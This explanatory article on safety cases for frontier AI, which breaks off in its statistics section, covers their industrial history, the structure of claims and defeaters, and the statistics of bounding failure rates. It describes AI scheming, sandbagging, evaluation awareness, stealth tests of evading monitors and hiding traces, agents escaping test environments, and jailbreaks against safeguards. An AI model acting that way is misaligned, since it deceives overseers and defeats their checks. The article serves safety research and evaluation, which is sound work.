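# Safety cases for advanced AI, and whether test results hold for the deployed model

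## What a safety case is, and which AI model it describes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way. The company that builds or runs the system writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or release a product, and someone else checks it before the decision-makers act on it. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

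*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) bases this definition on the British Ministry of Defence's. "Safe enough" requires the writer to name a level of risk. The paper's illustrative sketch sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. "In a stated way" ties the case to particular users and safeguards. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the system, while an AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts staff. The reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. A folder of test results or a checklist of good practice is not an argument, because the writer still has to explain why those results are good enough.

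### From reactors to AI

The safety case first appeared formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, a plant needs a licence before it can run, and one of the standard licence conditions is an adequate safety case. Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* that such rules rest on the ideas that whoever creates a risk must control it, and that the law should set goals and leave the solutions to the operator. Older regulation instead told a factory exactly who had to inspect which safety device on a power press, and when. Wilkinson doesn't object to such detailed rules for power presses, but argues that only the operator of a complicated installation knows it well enough to work out what could go wrong there.

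Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and a second chemical disaster occurred at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. A European directive then led to British regulations in 1984 that required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 men. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that every offshore operator should submit a safety case for each of its installations (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

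Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though practitioners mostly think they do. The best-known failure is that of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had delegated the safety case to the original manufacturers, who spent four years on it and concluded that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, wrote about it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Some 40% of the risks in the safety case were still open or poorly controlled at sign-off, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, fuel close to very hot pipes in a bay without fire suppression. Hardly anyone at the base that flew the Nimrods knew the document existed. Haddon-Cave calls this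 "paper safety". He also listed a dozen general faults, one of which bears directly on AI: safety cases for old aircraft described them as designed, ignoring the effects of age and wear.

Safety cases began to be applied to frontier AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In August AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI (then the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute), announced a research programme on safety cases, and the paper by Buhl and colleagues came out in October. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, which are their company-wide policies for managing severe risks. By September 2026 the approach had been extended from release to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI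 calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI concedes that such documents do not yet match those of aviation or nuclear power, and treats the full safety case as an aspirational "north star".

Some safety engineers think the AI field uses the term "safety case" without following much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the case at the design stage and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly write theirs after training, then argue that a system is safe because they found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. The complaint is fair, but developers can act on it only to a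 limited extent. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover an AI system's abilities after training rather than designing them line by line. An AI safety case therefore has to rely on tests for evidence that design records would help provide for an aircraft.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. Its safety case might claim that when a customer asks how much paracetamol is safe, the assistant names a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 answers. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. The *evidence* is that pharmacists graded the assistant's answers to 40,000 dosing questions and found no dangerous ones. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.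 Here, it is that the questions came from real customers' messages, pharmacists can recognise a dangerous dose, and 40,000 answers without one are enough to support a rate that low.

Suppose someone then notices that all 40,000 questions were in English, while a fifth of the chain's customers write in Polish. This is a *defeater*, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case. General unease about chatbots would not count, because it gives the chain nothing to check. In response to the language gap, the chain can test the assistant in Polish, switch it off for Polish, or make a weaker claim.

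Real safety cases arrange claims in layers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), gives the example of a claim that a reactor is safe to restart with its graphite in its current condition and to run for a set number of years. "Safe" and "current condition" are vague, so claims further down have to define them in measurable terms, until each of the lowest claims has evidence to settle it. On this view, evidence that supports no claim is worthless, however much of it there is. Inspectors also have to ask whether the evidence matches the real situation, and whether the people making the case have themselves looked for counter-claims, or defeaters, and dealt with them.

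The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. A reader of such a case can see the test scores but cannot judge whether the tests were the right ones.

### Cannot, could not get away with it, would not

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments by what keeps the harm from happening. A developer can argue that the system is unable to do the harm, even if it or its user tries. Or the system may be able to, but safeguards such as filters and monitoring would stop it. Or the system could do the harm and nothing would stop it, yet there is good reason to trust that it will not. (For AI much more powerful than today's, they add a fourth possibility, relying on the judgement of AI advisers that have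 earned credibility.)

Inability is the easiest of these to test, because a developer only has to show the limit of what the system can do. In August 2024 AISI wrote that capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing AI models lacked the necessary abilities. That argument is harder to make now. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents fall well short of irreversible loss of control, but they push developers towards arguments about safeguards and trust, which need evidence of how a system behaves as well as what it can do. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts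 that anyone knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for an AI model capable enough to be dangerous.

Test results alone would not make a complete safety case. When AISI published a template for inability arguments, it noted that a full case would also have to cover matters such as whether the organisation has a sound safety culture and whether the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training.

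### Who writes it and who reads it

The developer writes the case because nobody else knows the system as well, which is the reason Wilkinson gives. An internal team or an outside auditor then reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides whether to accept it. In the older industries, one regulator often both reviews the case and makes the decision. Wilkinson notes that once the regulator has accepted a case, running the installation other than as the case describes is an offence.

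Few readers of AI safety cases have that kind of power. AISI tests AI models and studies safety cases, but it is not a regulator, and the Commons committee stresses that AISI sees new models before release only when companies choose to cooperate. The committee also found that Britain has no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no legal framework for frontier AI. For now, the most influential readers tend to work for the company that wrote the case. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes OpenAI's guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Under the guidelines, a second employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors are to get enough access to check the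 case's contents.

Under a popular proposal, if third-party auditors found a company's safety case unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had answered them. Westover expects commercial pressure to turn these audits into a formality. The worry is hard to dismiss because the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had reviewers and still failed.

A company that uses an AI it did not train may also write a safety case. The pharmacy chain, for example, rents its model from a developer. Lee and colleagues point out that the developer may update the model without the chain's control or even its knowledge. Even a careful safety case could then describe a model the chain no longer runs.

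### Two meanings of "model"

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn that "model" means different things in different fields, and an AI safety case needs at least two of the meanings. An *AI model* is the trained network that produces the answers. A *statistical model* is the set of equations and assumptions that turns test data into an estimate of risk. When the pharmacy chain infers a rate below one in 10,000 from 40,000 clean answers, it uses a statistical model to draw a conclusion about an AI model, and it can be wrong about either.

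The term "the AI model" doesn't specify exactly what was tested. Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a developer can save them at any point. Each saved set is a *snapshot*, and one product name may cover a whole series of them. Customers use the *deployed system*, which is a snapshot together with its standing instructions (the system prompt), its filters and tools, the routing of requests, and the numerical precision at which it all runs.

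Bloomfield and Rushby note that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. They explain that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so it makes little sense to call a component safe on its own. By that standard, an AI safety case should cover the deployed system as its actual users use it, but the tests were very often run on something else.

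### Why a good test result may not describe real use

The *failure probability* is the chance that one use of the system produces the harm named in the claim. Even if the pharmacy's 40,000 clean answers are genuine, this probability may be higher than they suggest.

There may be too few tests. A driver who commutes for a month without an accident has learned almost nothing about whether to expect one every ten years or every fifty. The AI failures that matter most are meant to be very rare, so it takes a great many tests before their absence shows much about how often they happen.

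More trials do not help if the statistical model is wrong. Someone owns two mains-powered alarm clocks, each of which fails one morning in a hundred, and calculates that both will fail together one morning in ten thousand. The figure for each clock is right, but the calculation assumes that the clocks fail independently, and a power cut would stop both. A developer makes the same mistake by treating a filter and a human reviewer as independent barriers when one well-disguised request would get past both. Doubt about the structure of a calculation, rather than the numbers in it, is called *model-form uncertainty*.

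The test result may also come from a different version of the model. *Model-version uncertainty* is doubt about how far results from the tested snapshot or configuration hold for the deployed one. Similarly, a friend's accurate report on a restaurant may no longer apply if the cook has since left. Mismatches between what was assessed and what is in use were familiar before AI. Wilkinson remarks that inspectors quite often find an installation that does not match its own safety case, though sometimes the difference is an improvement.

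Finally, the same version can behave differently under different *test conditions*, meaning the requests, tools and surroundings used in a test. A learner may drive well on a dry morning with an examiner in the car but differently on a wet night with friends, partly because the road has changed and partly because the examiner is gone. Similarly, users make stranger requests than testers think of, and an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it, a tendency known as *evaluation awareness*. According to Bu, OpenAI's guidelines have staff track this tendency during training.

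## Stating the claim and building the argument

The claim that an AI assistant "is safe" is testable only once someone has specified which decision the claim supports, which harm it rules out and which system it describes. The writer of a safety case settles those points first, then splits the claim into parts small enough for evidence to support. Starting from the test results tends to produce a claim written to fit the tests, though it is tempting because the results often exist already.

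### The parts of a claim

The writer of a safety case first has to state which decision it supports. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) studied a case published by Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used it to approve a release or written it as research. The decision affects how much evidence is enough, since a public release needs more than a trial by forty engineers. The writer also has to say which risks the case covers. Companies usually sort risks into categories such as misuse by people and misalignment, meaning that the AI model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Separate cases for misuse and misalignment can miss a harm that requires both.

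The claim must also define the harm, because official thresholds for "severe harm" differ. Barrett and colleagues cite New York's RAISE Act, which sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Britain's National Protective Security Authority defines "severe" as 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds of losses. On deaths alone, an accident that killed 70 people would meet the first threshold but not the second.

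The acceptable level of harm may be a number, such as the pharmacy chain's one dangerous answer in 10,000. Feakins and colleagues point to a principle that British safety regulation often uses instead, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, an operator keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A third option is to require that the AI system be no worse than the person or program that does the job now. Lee and colleagues observe that AI developers often resort to this comparison when they have no correct answers to score against, and that nobody ever formally certified the baseline.

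The description of the system must do much more than name an AI model. Barrett and colleagues wrote one for the DeepMind case that lists eleven components, including the AI model, the software that assembles the prompt, the memory, the tools, the access controls, the monitors and the people who can stop the system. The description must also specify the users just as carefully. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", which might mean one research laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

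Finally, the claim needs an end date and conditions that would end it sooner. The date matters more than usual for AI because the developer is often working to improve the abilities whose absence makes the system safe. For example, the abilities to plan and to understand its surroundings make an AI agent more useful, but would also help it deceive.

The pharmacy chain's claim might then read: "From 1 March to 31 August, when adult customers ask the website assistant in English about paracetamol, fewer than one answer in 10,000 will recommend more than 4 grams a day. This holds for the snapshot, system prompt and dose filter listed in the annex." The wording is clumsy, but readers can easily see that the claim doesn't cover questions in Polish, questions from children, or answers given in September.

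The writer then divides the claim. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use three kinds of step:

- *Decomposition* splits a claim into several smaller ones. The pharmacy's claim might become: the test questions resemble real ones, the graders catch dangerous answers, and the tested system is the one that customers use.
- *Substitution* swaps a claim for another that is easier to support, as when the chain counts dangerous answers because it cannot count poisoned customers.
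- *Evidence incorporation* explains why a particular result supports the claim directly above it.

Unless the smaller claims logically imply the larger one, a decomposition or substitution also needs a *side-claim*, which states why the smaller claims are an adequate replacement. Side-claims are easy to forget, but checking them is the only way to notice that something is missing from the list of smaller claims.

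### An AI model that cannot scheme

Google DeepMind's case appeared in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. It addresses the danger that Gemini 2.5 Pro might *scheme*, or covertly pursue aims its developer did not intend. The top claim, as Barrett and colleagues reproduce it, is that a given AI model, used in a given way, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This is an inability argument, so DeepMind does not have to show that Gemini's aims are good, which would be much harder.

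The argument has two branches. According to the first, a misaligned AI model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can put them to use. According to the second, Gemini lacks at least one of the two. Writing H for severe harm, S for the stealth and A for the awareness:

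H requires both S and A.
Gemini lacks S, or Gemini lacks A.
Therefore Gemini cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows, so any weakness has to be in the premises.

The stealth threshold is based on a comparison with employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled insiders from sabotaging or taking over their companies. If a company watches an AI model at least as closely as it watches its staff, and the AI model resembles a person in the ways that matter for oversight, then the AI model would also need top human skill to get away with anything serious. The awareness threshold is based on expert opinion that an AI model cannot scheme without some understanding of its situation. DeepMind considered three ways an AI model might cause harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, or steering the decisions of the people it advises.

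For the second branch, DeepMind built five stealth challenges and eleven awareness challenges. In one stealth challenge, the AI model must do something subversive and then remove the traces before a later check. In another, it must word prohibited content so that a monitoring program lets it through. A third tests whether it can sway a person's decision unnoticed, which AI models did 35–56% of the time. In most of the awareness challenges, the AI model works as an agent on a Linux computer and can finish its task only by noticing and changing a configuration file.

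Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level, the point at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger protections. Two out of eleven is low but not zero, so the conclusion depends on the pass mark, which Barrett and colleagues consider arbitrary.

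DeepMind itself lists many of the defeaters, several of which concern the comparison with employees. An AI model might write code too advanced for any reviewer to follow, act faster than people can respond, or get more opportunities than a human insider. Reviewers may check less carefully when AI-written code arrives in bulk, and commercial pressure may discourage a company from watching as closely as the argument assumes. Each of these would reduce the stealth an AI model needs, making a score of two out of five less reassuring.

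Other defeaters concern the tests. The challenges may be too hard or too specific, so an AI model could fail them and still be capable of real sabotage. The human results used for comparison are few and noisy. Better supporting software might bring out abilities that the tests missed. The model might also have recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed (*sandbagging*). If so, its score is only a lower bound on its abilities.

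Sandbagging is the most damaging of these because it affects both halves of the second branch, the stealth tests and the awareness tests. An AI model that recognised the tests and held back could fail both sets, even though recognising them requires the awareness that the case says it lacks. So if sandbagging makes the stealth tests misleading, the awareness tests may not support the conclusion either.

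DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future, and for immediate successors within four months. It had a basis for including successors, because Google sets alert thresholds far enough below the critical level that a model under the alert threshold is unlikely to have a successor over the critical level before the next regular round of tests. The four months ran from May 2025, so the case does not cover the Gemini models of 2026.

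### Safeguards that cost attackers time

Once an AI model has a dangerous ability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer in this position, whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not increase the expected harm from one class of misuse by more than a threshold T. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards the harm.

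The top claim splits into three subclaims. First, the assistant can add to this risk only by helping novices along one pathway. Second, the safeguards and the developer's promised responses keep the risk on that pathway below T. Third, the safeguards will stay in place. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse, screens requests and answers with separate classifiers, checks users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It also pays for reports of *jailbreaks*, inputs that get around the safeguards, and retrains the assistant every 24 hours to resist newly found ones.

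To measure this, the developer hires a *red team* to try to break the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the pathway, and each red-team member tries to get them answered. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards), then plots a curve for each member of the number of requests answered against the hours spent.

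Some details of real use would distort such a test. If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts, its members would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds a time penalty for every ban they would have received. A second team works out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that time determines the penalty. Patching only once a day could overstate what a novice would gain, because a red-team member who finds a jailbreak could use it on the whole list of requests before the next patch, whereas experts judge that a real novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after three successful requests, whichever comes first.

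#### From hours to risk

The curves show how much the safeguards delay an attacker. Whether that delay is enough depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. A statistical model with seven inputs, called the *uplift model*, accounts for this.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | attempts per year | expert judgement |
| D | expected damage from a successful attempt | expert judgement |
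| f(t) | how attackers' total time t is distributed | expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | chance of success after time t without the assistant | expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | the same, with an assistant that has no safeguards | experts, using capability tests |
| Q | useful requests per day without safeguards | experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | red team |

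The risk in any scenario is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

To find the success curve with safeguards, p_post, the developer takes the curve without them and moves each point later by the time spent on evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

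An attacker who needs 90 answers and can use three a day has 30 days of work. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 90 as they would have had on day 30 with an unguarded assistant.

An example with invented figures shows how the parts of the argument combine. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success does £500 million of damage. Suppose also that 70% of the attackers give up after one month, 25% after three months and 5% after a year. These three groups' chances of success are 0%, 0.1% and 1% with no assistant, and 1%, 4% and 10% with an unguarded one. If safeguards take two hours to evade for every hour of useful work, everything takes three times as long and the chances become 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

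Averaged over the three groups, the chance of success is 0.075% with no assistant, 2.2% with an unguarded one and 0.57% with a safeguarded one. Multiplying each by 20 attempts and £500 million gives expected yearly damage of £7.5 million, £220 million and £57 million. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is £49.5 million, just under a threshold of £50 million.

Doubling either the number of attempts or the damage doubles the uplift. The number of very persistent attackers is just as important, though less obviously so. If 10% of attackers last a year instead of 5%, with correspondingly fewer quitting after a month, the uplift rises to £69 million and the system fails. Safeguards that work by slowing attackers down do little against people with plenty of time, and the developer has to estimate how many such people there are without having encountered them. The red team, which is the expensive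 part and looks most like a test, supplies one of the seven inputs.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that they can all be made cautious, and they prefer it to having no model. That seems right, as long as anyone who quotes the result also gives the guesses that went into it. However, a developer who overstates every input will keep raising false alarms.

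#### After release

Once the assistant is public, far more people attack its safeguards. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the forecast risk approaches T, by restricting access if nothing else works. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross T, because novices need time to use the assistant's help. There would be no such margin if someone could cause the harm with only a few answers from the assistant, and Clymer and colleagues do not claim to have solved that case.

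Lower down in the argument, the developer also has to claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the AI model behaves in tests as it will in deployment. The second claim rests partly on a judgement that AI models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement was based on the models of the time, so the developer has to reassess it for each new model.

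### Behaviour in deployment as a claim of its own

Buhl and colleagues give this question much more prominence. One of the four key claims in their debate sketch is that the system's behaviour will stay similar during deployment.

The imagined system is a slightly superhuman research agent that an AI company runs in an offline data centre. Staff send in a question, the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the data centre is then wiped. The developer has trained the agent through *debate*, a method meant for questions whose answers humans cannot easily check by themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge that imitates human judgement decides which one is right, and training rewards the winner.

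The four claims form a chain:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate will not drift above a somewhat larger fraction ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause unacceptable harm.

The third claim is needed because the error rate in the fourth comes from training but is applied to the deployed agent. The agent may meet unfamiliar questions in deployment, or it may have behaved well in training only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues address both worries by continuing the training throughout deployment. The developer keeps using the debate game to judge every action the agent takes and updates the weights at short, regular intervals, so the agent is under the same pressure to be honest as before. The evidence for the third claim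 then mostly concerns whether the updates come often enough and reach every running copy.

This is an unusual way to connect a test to a deployed system. Most developers would try to show that they serve the same snapshot they tested. Here the snapshot keeps changing by design, and only the error rate is supposed to stay constant. The sketch lists as a defeater the risk that further training will make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do harm.

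The number of bad actions matters because of the fourth claim. If one run involves 1,000 actions and ε is 0.2%, the developer should expect about two bad actions. If sabotaging a piece of research without detection takes at least 20, the agent is very unlikely to manage it, even if every error is the worst one available, as the sketch cautiously assumes. The argument holds only in a *low-stakes* setting, where the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between updates, is small compared with everything at stake. Where one action could be disastrous, retraining comes too late, and both the third and the fourth claim fail.

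Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines, so the sketch is more useful as a list of what remains to be proved. For example, nobody knows how to show that an agent has not held back its best strategies during training to keep it from reinforcing them.

### Hazards, and the system around the AI model

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI safety cases tend to start in the wrong place. A safety engineer first describes the system and its setting, then lists the hazards, meaning every potential source of harm. For each hazard, the engineer estimates how likely and how serious the harm is, and removes the hazard or reduces the risk. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the safety case reports the results. AI developers, by contrast, often begin with one or two catastrophic abilities and test for those.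 Feakins and colleagues ask whether an ordinary fault, such as a badly specified goal, then becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides.

They sketch an alternative built around two hazardous events, one of which is that an AI model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model learns the relevant knowledge from its training data, which is too vast to clean completely. Training on human feedback makes harmful answers rarer but does not eliminate them, so the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, a further safety-training method. The risk owner then has to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as more flattery of users. The full argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, whereas DeepMind's evidence about Gemini consists almost entirely of tests on the finished model.

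Ibrahim Habli, one of the three York authors, also led a larger proposal along the same lines. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object that safety cases for frontier AI consider a model's abilities apart from any particular setting where it is used. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and human autonomy. An integrated case connects the technical claims to the social and engineering ones. For example, if an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis, the case should make it possible to trace the clinical risk of an unnecessary drug to the training penalty for recommending it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including hazard analysis.

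The BIG argument has four parts, which cover ethics, the whole system in its setting, any AI models built for a specific purpose, and general-purpose AI models. Most frontier safety cases would fit in the fourth. Habli and colleagues point out that even the ability to help a non-expert develop a biological weapon is not a property of the AI model alone, since harm also requires a person with the intent and the materials.

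Lee and colleagues give the best reason for departing from classical hazard analysis, which assumes a system with fixed boundaries, a precise specification and parts whose failures engineers understand. A general-purpose AI model has none of these. Its behaviour varies with the prompt and new uses create new risks, so a list of hazards drawn up during design would be badly incomplete. Part of the complaint also does not hold for the published cases. Clymer and colleagues begin by analysing how the harm could occur and keep measuring after release, and the central evidence in the debate sketch is about how the developer trained the agent.

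The York group has the stronger argument on hazard analysis, though. The safeguards case depends on the claim that the assistant can raise the risk through only one pathway, and the support for that claim is expert assessment of capability tests. DeepMind names three kinds of sabotage but doesn't argue that the list is complete. When a list of hazards may be incomplete, there is good reason to keep searching and to record how thorough the search was.

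The complaint about context depends partly on who writes which case. The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot describe every workplace that will use it, but each customer can describe its own. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They built a case for the whole system that covered the company's own setting and safeguards and used DeepMind's scheming case as a possible component. They concluded that customers would benefit from component cases like this, and that frontier developers do not currently supply them.

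## Bounding a failure probability from tests

The pharmacy chain claims that its assistant names a dangerous dose in fewer than one answer in 10,000, and it has 40,000 graded answers without a dangerous one. Deriving the claim from this result requires one line of algebra and several assumptions, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

### When every test is clean

Let p be the failure probability, and suppose a tester runs n independent tests, each with probability p of failing. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. The tester decides how much luck is too much to believe in, usually anything with a probability α below 5%, and finds the p at which a clean run has exactly that probability:

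(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

This p is the upper bound. Any higher failure probability would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. When n is large, the formula is very close to −ln(α)/n, and since ln(0.05) is about −3, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Multiplying the bound by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures that the tests cannot rule out:

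| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | 3/n | Expected failures a day at the bound, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 9,936 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 998 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000999% | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives an upper bound, and the system may never fail. Still, a company that has run 3,000 clean tests cannot rule out nearly a thousand failures a day. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), certifying a failure probability of one in a billion takes three billion clean runs.

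For the pharmacy chain, 40,000 clean answers give a 95% upper bound of about one in 13,350, so the claim holds. At 99% confidence, the same data give a bound of one in 8,700, and the claim fails. The chain therefore has to choose its confidence level before it sees the results. It should also fix the number of tests in advance. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that the usual intervals assume this, and a tester who stops when the results look good breaks the assumption. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure not seen before. That bound stays valid as testing continues, so testers who don't want to fix the number of tests in advance can stop once it falls below their threshold.

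The chance that a system's failure rate is below its 95% upper bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before anyone tested it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a bad system would pass a test. An AI model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59.4% of the time. A model that fails once in 100 would do so only 0.5% of the time. An AdvBench run with no failures is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but very weak evidence against a 0.1% one. Kaur wants developers to publish the upper bound, which is one in 174 for such a run, instead of saying that they observed no harmful outputs. Few publish enough for a reader to calculate it. In nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found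 only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled 9,000 answers from each of several AI models. If only harmful answers count as failures, Google's small Gemma 3N would produce 5,361 failures per 100,000 uses. If answers that should have been refusals also count, the figure rises to 19,504. This change in definition alters the estimate much more than most statistical refinements do.

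### When some tests fail

If x of the n tests fail, the tester looks for the p at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. The upper bound solves

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = α

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. With x = 0 only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which is the clean-run formula again. The lower bound solves the matching equation for x or more failures, with the sum running from x to n. Together the two bounds form the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which dates from 1934. A 95% interval with two ends splits the 5% between them, so each equation uses 2.5%. Some researchers, including Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, keep the 2.5% even when nothing has failed. Their upper bound is then about 3.7/n, so a reader comparing two papers should check which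 convention each one follows.

One failure in 3,000 tests raises the one-sided upper bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and three failures raise it to 0.26%. For the pharmacy chain, a single dangerous answer among the 40,000 would raise the bound to about one in 8,400, which is too high to support the claim. The chain would then need about 47,400 answers in total, with no second failure, to support it. It can't fix the fault and stop counting the failure, because the other 39,999 answers came from the unfixed assistant. Bounding the failure probability of a changed version requires separate methods.

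Kaur works through a real example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older AI model. Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%, which is informative. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted failures by prompt rather than by response. Users receive individual responses, and the published numbers are not enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

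### Many answers to the same prompt

The formulas require independent tests. AI evaluations often don't meet this requirement, because asking one question a hundred times takes much less work than writing a hundred questions. If a model has refused a request 99 times, it will probably refuse it the hundredth time too, so the tester learns little from that last trial. The model's failures may all occur on requests that the testers never wrote.

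Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt. At ρ = 0, one answer carries no information about the next. At ρ = 1, all the answers to a prompt pass or fail together. With m answers per prompt and n answers in total, the effective number of tests is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

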